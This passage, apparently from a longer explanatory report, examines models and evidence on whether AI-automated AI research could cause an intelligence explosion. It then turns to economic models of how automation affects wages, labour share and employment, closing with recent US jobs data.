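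Suppose that just after full automation, A is growing at a rate of 1.1 a year, which would triple it in a year if that rate held, and that λ − β is 0.2. Each tripling then raises the growth rate by about 25 percent. The first tripling takes about eleven months, the second nine and the third seven. Because each is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many triplings would occur within 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1.1) years, or about four and a half. The table compares this with a steady loop and a fading one that start at the same speed.

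| Years after automation | Accelerating (λ − β = 0.2) | Steady (λ − β = 0) | Fading (λ − β = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 times as efficient | 3 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 18 times | 9 times | 6 times |
| 3 | 220 times | 27 times | 13 times |
| 4 | 40,000 times | 81 times | 23 times |

After one year the three are hard to tell apart. Even the fading loop makes software 23 times as efficient in four years, so AI could become much cheaper to use without an intelligence explosion.

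Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, illustrate the model with another team's central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give an r of about 1.39. If software is improving at a rate that would double it every four and a half months, the formula reaches infinity after about 17 months. They warn that this is not a forecast. The estimate for λ is surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast.

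### Why no real process reaches infinity

In the example with λ − β at 0.2, the twentieth tripling would have to take about five days and the thirtieth about half a day. In that time, the AI would have to find an improvement, build it into a new system, test that system and use it to work on the next improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time* and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. A company can install a faster program for running its models almost at once, but many improvements take effect only when it trains a new model, which can take weeks or months.

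A delay in the feedback loop stops growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be explosive. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay and find that, in the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by r during each delay. With r at 1.39 and a delay of six months, ten doublings would become about 14 after six months and 19 after a year. Software that had improved a thousandfold would, a year later, have improved roughly 600,000-fold in total. Retraining time is therefore a good argument against a takeoff within days, but a weak argument against years of progress happening in months.

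### Efficiency and capability

The model treats better software as equivalent to having more researchers. Karthik Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much of that work a given set of chips can do.

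AI can raise research output by only a limited amount unless it can do every research task and has plenty of chips to run on. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and a company has unlimited chips. Its human researchers move to the other half, which then limits output. Tadepalli puts the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61, which would cap research output at about six times its original level. If AI could do 90 percent of tasks, the cap would be about 370 times. Now suppose AI can do every task, but the company's chips can run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones. Research output could then at most double.

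An explosion therefore needs returns above one for both kinds of progress. To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli used METR's *time horizon*, the time people need for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months on software and research tasks. He combined this trend with data on how long different tasks take people and got returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, he relied mainly on published estimates and got 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

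He simulated the model many times with different values from these ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of runs. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of them. This weakens Patel's argument from mathematics, because a famous proof is evidence of capability, and the more likely obstacle is how quickly AI can do the same work with fewer resources.

The 49 percent depends on the model's assumptions and is not the overall chance of an intelligence explosion. The model assumes that AI will keep gaining research tasks at a rate inferred from past trends. It counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those that a company needs to train models and test ideas.

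The outcome could depend on how many chips are available for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. Tadepalli (2026) uses it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* to study how the two inputs work together. In this formula, doubling research labour without adding chips makes progress only about 46 percent faster. Suppose λ is 1.2 and β is 1 when labour and chips grow together, so that r is 1.2. If the chips stay fixed, the effective λ falls to 0.66, and so does r, and the acceleration fades. Epoch AI's calculation, mentioned earlier, sets a stricter limit, because in it a shortage of experiments eventually stops extra thinking from helping at all.

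### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the current pace comes from a METR team that studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, data on computing and staffing, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

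The AI Futures Project's November forecasts used this team's estimate that the pace had doubled. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

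Two further details make the doubling less certain. Anthropic's progress had been rather slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). However, the unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

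METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other companies speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, including whether anything is about to slow progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

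METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. If AI lets researchers try many more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test them. In Greenblatt's formula, progress doubles if research labour alone grows about three and a half times, or if labour and research chips both double. Tadepalli's analysis allows for extra research chips and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because Tadepalli's argument concerns the chips that run experiments.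 The argument matters a great deal for forecasts of a software explosion, which would have to continue on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, drew a more dramatic conclusion from the same report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning has three steps:

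1. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and better software. If training compute has not sped up, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

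In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the match with her arithmetic striking, but METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Her arithmetic also gives sceptics an argument, because if ten times the labour only doubles the pace, AI has to multiply labour many times over again for the next doubling.

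Not all experts expected this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two, although METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

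### How much research AI does, and how well

Counting the work AI does is easier than measuring how much it speeds up progress. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the trend covers only six months, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. AI has also probably taken over the easiest work first.

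OpenAI's figures for its own research organisation have a similar weakness. According to Li and colleagues, by mid-August 2026 it was running AI agents for 3.1 working days for every day a human worked. That figure includes time agents spend on bad ideas, so it doesn't measure research progress. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments and giving agents more complex tasks, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had added computing power too, and that people still had to steer the work and deal with bottlenecks.

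Code output has risen even faster, but the increase is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR still thinks the figure implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. Narayanan's arithmetic about software engineers applies here too. If coding was half the work behind each experiment, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either the other work limits output less strictly or much of the new code has little value. One reader's experience supports the second explanation, since his company can now test product ideas more cheaply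 but finds good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the same piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is direct evidence that AI is getting better at one kind of efficiency research. Engineers have probably already made the easiest improvements to the code that a leading company actually uses, so there is less room to speed it up.

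In surveys since early 2026, researchers have reported large productivity gains from AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an average reported gain of fourfold from Mythos Preview, compared with a median of twofold from Claude Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. Greenblatt put the true gain from Mythos at about 1.6-fold, which Todd calculated would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR also criticised the small sample and framing of the company's survey of how staff used its models. METR's own research had found that people judge such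 gains poorly.

An experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, the difference probably came from the models and not from who chose to use them. But the pilot covers a single task with a clear score, and METR counted only human time. It also compares one AI model with another, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI.

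### Why sceptics expect the loop to fade

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If the threshold for sustaining itself is one, today's loop is at about 0.1 to 0.2, far below Tadepalli's estimates.

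Naam's main reason is that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep improving at the same pace. As ideas get harder to find, better AI might be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He also thinks AI's best results overstate its usefulness, because real research is harder than benchmarks. In September he saw no sign of a runaway acceleration, and he thought OpenAI's data on its own research showed that the loop was weak. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found, in November 2026, that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last.

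An intelligence explosion can still happen even if each doubling of software efficiency requires more work than the last. Once AI does all the research, each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If they do not duplicate each other's work, the next doubling can require up to twice as much work without taking longer. Progress slows only if each doubling requires more than twice as much work as the one before.

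The same figures can therefore support either side. Suppose a company's software efficiency and research effort both double every year. A sceptic would point out that the company has to work twice as hard each year to keep the same pace. Someone who expects an explosion would reply that returns are about one, right at the threshold, and that automated researchers would supply the extra effort themselves. If research effort had to quadruple every year to double efficiency, returns would be only one half, and the sceptic would be right. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so people who agree on the theory can still reach very different answers.

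Naam and METR also looked at different models, and Naam wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The unreleased models make that conclusion much less plausible. METR's result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that nothing has sped up, but weaker evidence against Naam's estimate of the loop's strength, because progress can double in speed while returns remain below one. AI took over much of the work within a year, which is a gain a company can get only once.

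The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis he rejects is that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, imagined a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. It is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that growth is fast today.

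He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily caught fish go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The computer industry kept doubling its hardware's power from 1971 to 2014, but its research productivity fell eighteenfold, so each doubling came to require far more people and money.

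These examples are good evidence that β is large in many fields. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if research produced its own researchers, because past improvements in drugs and chips did not do that. The hardware example also gives some support to the other side, since enough extra effort kept progress going for more than four decades.

Thorstad's warning about extending curves is harder to answer. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures. The curve implied that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed long before that date. The curve fitted the past well but didn't account for the changes that would end the trend. An intelligence explosion could also slow after a few years. The hypothesis Thorstad attacks would then be false, but AI might already have passed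 the best human experts.

### How to tell whether the loop sustains itself

An explosion could be well under way before anyone could be sure of it. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the original pace of new ideas, sees each one arrive, and has to decide whether the pace is steady or accelerating. Suppose each idea improves software by 10 percent, and λ and β have the values that give an r of 1.39. Their formula implies that the observer needs to see about 29 ideas to keep the chance of a wrong answer to 5 percent. By then software would be about 15 times as efficient, and about 11 of the 17 months before the formula reached infinity would have passed.

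Real observers know much less. They see papers, benchmark scores and new models, often months late, and have to guess which results matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Anyone counting each manuscript as an idea would have had to lower the count, and still would not have known how many of the remaining 719 were useful.

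The most useful measurement would be how fast software efficiency improves at the leading companies, and how that rate responds to extra research effort when the number of research chips stays the same. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

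A company could test this directly by giving one team a fixed number of chips, letting the team use each new AI model as it arrived, and recording every month how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks became. If the gains kept speeding up after AI had taken over nearly all the work, returns would probably be above one. If they sped up while AI was taking over and then slowed, the loop would be fading. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham listed among METR's *Notes*, presents a paper on whether feedback from AI research could be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

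People outside the companies can look for signs of a speed-up in the price of renting chips. Todd argues that if AI workers became as useful as people, the price of running them would rise towards what they earn for their users. An H100, a common AI chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent in spring 2026, and he estimated that it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year, but had just risen by 30 percent in four months. The rise could mean that software was improving faster than companies could add chips, or only that more customers wanted AI for ordinary work, which would raise prices even if AI research were not speeding itself up.

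## Whether more capable machines leave less paid work

The same AI could leave workers with nearly all of a country's income or hardly any of it. Much depends on how easily machines can replace people, so forecasters who agree on how fast AI will improve can still disagree about jobs.

### Two economies with the same machines

Suppose an economy makes everything from machine work, M, and human work, H, with equal weights:

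output = (½ × M^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between H and M. H stays at 1 while AI raises M, the amount of machine work, from 1 to 100.

| | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (M = 1) | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| After, elasticity 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, machines need people to work alongside them. Output only about doubles, and nearly all of it goes to workers because labour is scarce. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about thirtyfold and labour's share falls to 9 percent, but the wage rises to 5.5 times its original level, compared with 3.9 times when the elasticity is 0.5.

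Even perfect replacements would not lower pay in this example. An hour of human work would add as much to output as before, so the wage would stay at 0.5 while output rose about fiftyfold.

### What can lower wages

Wages can fall if production also needs something that does not grow. Edhan and Hellman's model includes buildings and ordinary equipment. If these do not grow while artificial workers multiply, people have to share them with the artificial workers. That is why an elasticity above 2.5 lowered total wages in the earlier example from their work.

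Wages can also fall because machines take over people's tasks. The formula above gives people half the weight in production however good the machines become, but in practice, once a machine can do a task, nobody will pay a person more for it than the machine costs. Suppose a clerk types up 20 handwritten forms an hour for £15, or 75p a form, and software then reads them for 5p each. A clerk who keeps typing can earn at most £1 an hour. Most clerks will look for other work, and if enough of them apply to be receptionists, receptionists' pay will fall too.

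Nordhaus gives the example of "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Employers paid a premium for this skill in the nineteenth century. Calculating machines arrived around 1900, and today there is almost no demand for it.

### Nordhaus's growth model

Nordhaus asked what would happen if the easy-replacement case held for decades. In his main simulation, the number of workers stays constant, computers and software improve by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between them and labour is 1.25. As computers and software improve, they take a larger share of income, so each year's 10 percent improvement adds more to growth. Growth therefore speeds up even though the rate of improvement stays constant, and after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. With an elasticity below one, growth would not accelerate in this way.

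In this model, growth becomes explosive without an intelligence explosion, since AI never improves itself. By year 80 the owners of capital receive nearly all the income, but wages are growing by 200 percent a year, so workers do not become poor.

That result depends on treating all workers alike. Nordhaus also considered an economy in which computers replace unskilled workers perfectly and skilled workers only imperfectly. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of computers, while skilled wages rise sharply. If computers replaced doctors and professors instead, they would move into manual jobs, and workers' pay would become more equal.

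He used the model to work out what economists should see in the data as a singularity approached, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year. His 2015 draft had six tests. According to a summary in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, two of them checked whether wages were accelerating and whether capital was becoming very cheap, and neither was happening. A revision in January 2017 replaced those two with tests of the elasticity itself and of whether official figures were missing a lot of productivity growth. The version published in 2021 kept the new list.

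The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reports new data on three of the six tests, along with other indicators, and explains why it leaves out the other three.

| Expected near a singularity | Nordhaus's revised result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Unclear: close to one | No reading; hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | No | Neutral |
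| Rising share of income for capital | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | No reading; could go either way |
| Rising share of computers and software in all capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Much productivity growth missing from official figures | No | No reading; no regular data |

Hanson discussed the 2015 draft in *Failed Singularity Model*. Four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, and he added that the best estimates put the elasticity below one, which would rule out this kind of singularity. But he thought the paper set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

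The estimate of a century is the weakest part of Nordhaus's conclusion. Capital's share of American income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent, where growth takes off in his simulation, around 2100. This projection assumes a constant pace, but the process accelerates in his own model. An economy in the early decades of his simulation would also look unremarkable. The elasticity could change too once machines can do a whole job, and estimates from the era of spreadsheets reveal little about such machines.

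The Stanford readings can also mislead, because the lab compares each recent figure with what one would expect if the earlier trend had stopped in 2010. An old trend that simply continues can therefore count as strong evidence, as it does for capital's share. In July, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

Productivity is the most disputed test. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that American productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average annual growth over the past decade. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that the recent gains came mainly from falling working hours, whereas those of the 1990s boom came mainly from rising output. If so, the figures are poor evidence of a growth singularity. They would also be less reassuring about jobs, since labour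 displacement could take the form of shorter hours.

### Bottlenecks and who gets paid for them

Many economists expect the hard-replacement case to persist. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as a continuation of the automation that began with looms and steam engines. It builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some things become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the things that do not. Growth may in the end depend, as the paper puts it, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

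Suppose a family spends £10 of every £100 on things AI can make, and buys the same amount whatever they cost. Halving their price frees £5 for other purchases. Halving it again frees another £2.50. Even if these things became free, the family would gain only £10 in total, and it would then spend all its money on things AI can't make.

Nordhaus found a mild version of this in American data. Across 89 kinds of consumer spending between 1929 and 2012, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. The effect on growth was about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones still thinks it quite possible that AI will raise growth above the 2 percent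 a year that America has averaged for 150 years, but he expects such "weak links" to slow the acceleration.

Bottlenecks often benefit workers, such as the surveyor in the earlier house-sale example. But if the scarce thing is copper, building land or a grid connection rather than someone's labour, the money goes to whoever owns it. An economy could then grow slowly and still have little paid work.

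### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens to pay as the bottleneck tasks run out. They break all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a fact or reading a facial expression, and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need for each. As computing power grows, machines take over the tasks in that order. They assume that new occupations only recombine existing tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, combines reading, judging and rewording, which people did long before chatbots. Someone who believes, as Autor does, that technology creates new kinds of work will find this assumption too pessimistic, at least while machines cannot do the new tasks.

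The table applies their formula to an economy with ten units of machinery for each unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Only the share of tasks that machines can do changes from row to row.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
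| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation at first makes workers richer, because machines do the routine tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Once machines do more than about 70 percent of tasks, too many people compete for the remaining work, and pay falls. Between the third row and the fifth, workers lose three quarters of their peak wage, even though only people can do the last tenth of tasks. The elasticity is 0.5, as in the two-input example where workers received 99 percent of income, so a low elasticity protects workers only while there are enough tasks that machines cannot do.

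More machinery can delay the fall in wages. With 100 units instead of ten, the wage at 90 percent automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which pushes people out of tasks, and investment, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once every task is automated, the wage is 1 again, however much machinery there is.

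They simulate four versions of the race:

- If machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by roughly 2 percent a year and wages keep pace.
- If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. Output ends up growing by 18 percent a year.
- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
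- If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

In the last version, people could lose the ability to earn a living from work and later regain it, so the economic transition might not be permanent. "Collapse" means that a worker ends up earning no more than a machine that does the same work, which under Korinek and Suh's figures is a little over a third of the starting wage.

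These simulations hold technology fixed apart from automation. When Korinek and Suh also let machines do research, better technology makes every worker and machine more productive, and wages can recover even after full automation. Reversing the wage collapse in their simulations would require technology about 2.8 times as productive as at the start. An intelligence explosion might therefore be better for wages than a slower path to the same level of automation, because it could bring those improvements sooner.

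Scarce resources have the opposite effect. If minerals or land account for 10 percent of production and their supply cannot grow, then even in the slow first version, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker is worth no more than a machine. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two forces in one model, so they do not show which would be stronger.

An average wage can also hide large differences between workers. If people differ in the hardest task they can do, those who can't do anything beyond the machines' ability earn only what a machine would cost, while a shrinking group who can do harder tasks earns more and more.

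### Where wages settle

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers the end of this process, when computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He argues that an employer would then pay a person what it would cost to have computers do the same work. If it takes £8 of computing to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, a bookkeeper can earn up to £8 an hour.

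In Restrepo's model, that figure does not fall towards zero as chips become plentiful, because computing power can do everything the economy needs. Extra chips are useful even without extra workers, so the thousandth data centre adds as much output as the first. Each chip therefore keeps its value, and so does the work a person does in place of a chip. But the worker's pay stays flat while output grows with the number of chips. Suppose each of four billion workers does the equivalent of 10^17 calculations a second, a middling estimate for a human brain. If the world's computers reached 10^30 calculations a second, people would supply about 0.04 percent of the total, and labour's share of income could be no higher than that.

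Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn more than before. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did in the old economy. If an efficient market does not send them there, their work must be worth at least as much where they are.

In their *Discussion* of the paper, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find this much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's workers already use many machines and could lose from the next step. The zone would also have to compete with the AI economy for farmland, metals and energy. Restrepo concedes the point about scarce resources, but thinks AI would help expand their supply. The argument also covers only total pay, so some workers could still lose heavily.

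The transition to this end point depends on whether chips or algorithms are scarce. If AI can do a job but there are too few chips to run it everywhere, workers leave their old tasks and their pay changes gradually. If chips are plentiful but automating the job requires a better algorithm, discovering one can displace everyone in an occupation at once. Workers doing the last tasks that machines can't do have the most to lose, because their pay includes a premium for being irreplaceable.

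### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of *comparative advantage*, an idea from David Ricardo's theory of trade. A country that is worse than others at making everything can still profit from trade by making what it is least bad at, and people could do the same alongside superior machines.

Suppose a chip can write 100 reports or settle 10 customer disputes in an hour, while a person can write one report or settle one dispute. The chip is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each dispute it settles, while a person gives up only one. So the chips should write reports and people should settle disputes.

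This shows that people have something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. A person who settles one dispute an hour saves a tenth of a chip-hour. If a chip-hour costs £50, that work is worth at most £5 an hour, and if it costs £1, at most 10p. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but owners don't keep a horse in work when what it earns doesn't cover its feed.

This division of labour may not last either. In Restrepo's model, a growing economy needs more of everything essential, but the number of people is fixed. If settling disputes is essential and only people do it, the shortage of people soon limits growth, so some of the chips have to switch to settling disputes. The price of both kinds of work then depends on the computing power needed to do them. Comparative advantage supports high wages only while computing power is scarce enough to be expensive.

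### Work that people want people to do

Some customers care whether a person does the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see human effort, so a machine that ran faster than every athlete would not satisfy them. No amount of computing can replace human effort here, so machines don't limit athletes' pay. Korinek and Suh describe a wider class of "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society may reserve for people even when machines could do them.

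Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong in most services. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh expect pressure to replace human judges if AI proves fairer. They add that customers may one day be unable to tell whether a priest is a robot.

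Restrepo expects people to keep some work in hospitality and live entertainment because economic growth does not depend on this work and people may do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile. Such jobs could last a long time without ever paying well.

Even if customers strongly prefer human work, their spending on it may not support enough jobs. Suppose a country has 30 million workers and a national income of £3 trillion, and customers spend 5 percent of that income on work they want people to do, while machines do everything else. That comes to £5,000 a worker, far too little to live on. If national income were ten times as large, the same 5 percent would come to £50,000 a worker, though most of it might go to a few famous singers and athletes, as tends to happen in entertainment now, and people would still need affordable housing. Because the labour share is 5 percent in both cases,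 it is not enough on its own to tell which country has gone through the economic transition.

### Growth, pay and jobs can move separately

In an extended version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, and wages rise with technology. If computing power grows by 20 percent a year and the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find is 2, technology and wages grow by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent. Growth is explosive and wages double about every seven years, but labour's share of income still falls towards zero. Progress never accelerates into an intelligence explosion, because it depends on computing power, which grows at a fixed rate.

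Employment can differ from all of these. The models of Nordhaus, Korinek and Suh, and Restrepo have no unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone has work. Real countries have minimum wages and benefits, and people have rent to pay. Nordhaus points out that if income support sets a floor under pay, workers whose labour is worth less than that leave the labour market. Where a model predicts lower wages, a real country may therefore see lower employment instead. Jobs can also disappear while pay in the remaining ones rises, as in Edhan and Hellman's model.

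Superintelligence on its own would not determine any of these outcomes, because employers also care about price. An AI that is better than every accountant but costs £500 an hour to run would leave most accountants in their jobs. An AI far short of superintelligence could put more of them out of work if it were good enough and cost £2 an hour. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that for many visual tasks, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also warned in 2025 that some abilities might take vastly more computing, and gave the example of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar rules on which the best AI then scored 16 percent. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, which weakens that example but doesn't affect their point about price.

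## What employment and output data show so far

American employment figures for November 2026 are inconsistent with mass job loss. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Nonfarm payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, effectively no change, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Average hourly pay was 3.0 percent higher than a year before.

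However, unemployment fell because fewer people were looking for work. Slightly fewer people had jobs than a year earlier, even though the adult population had grown by 1.2 million. The participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, dropped from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. If it had stayed at 62.5 percent with the same number of people in work, unemployment would have been about 5.1 percent.

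AI is probably not the main reason participation has fallen. Participation has hardly changed since January, so most of the drop came before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. Retirements in an ageing population also lower it. Only 328,000 people had given up looking for work because they thought there was no job for them, 120,000 fewer than in October.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide job losses that fall on a small group. The best-known evidence of such losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect and splits the ranking into five groups.

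Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

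The 2025 version of the study became famous for a 13 percent relative decline, but that figure was adjusted for changes at each firm, so it isn't directly comparable with the new measure. On the new measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by four points over the following year.

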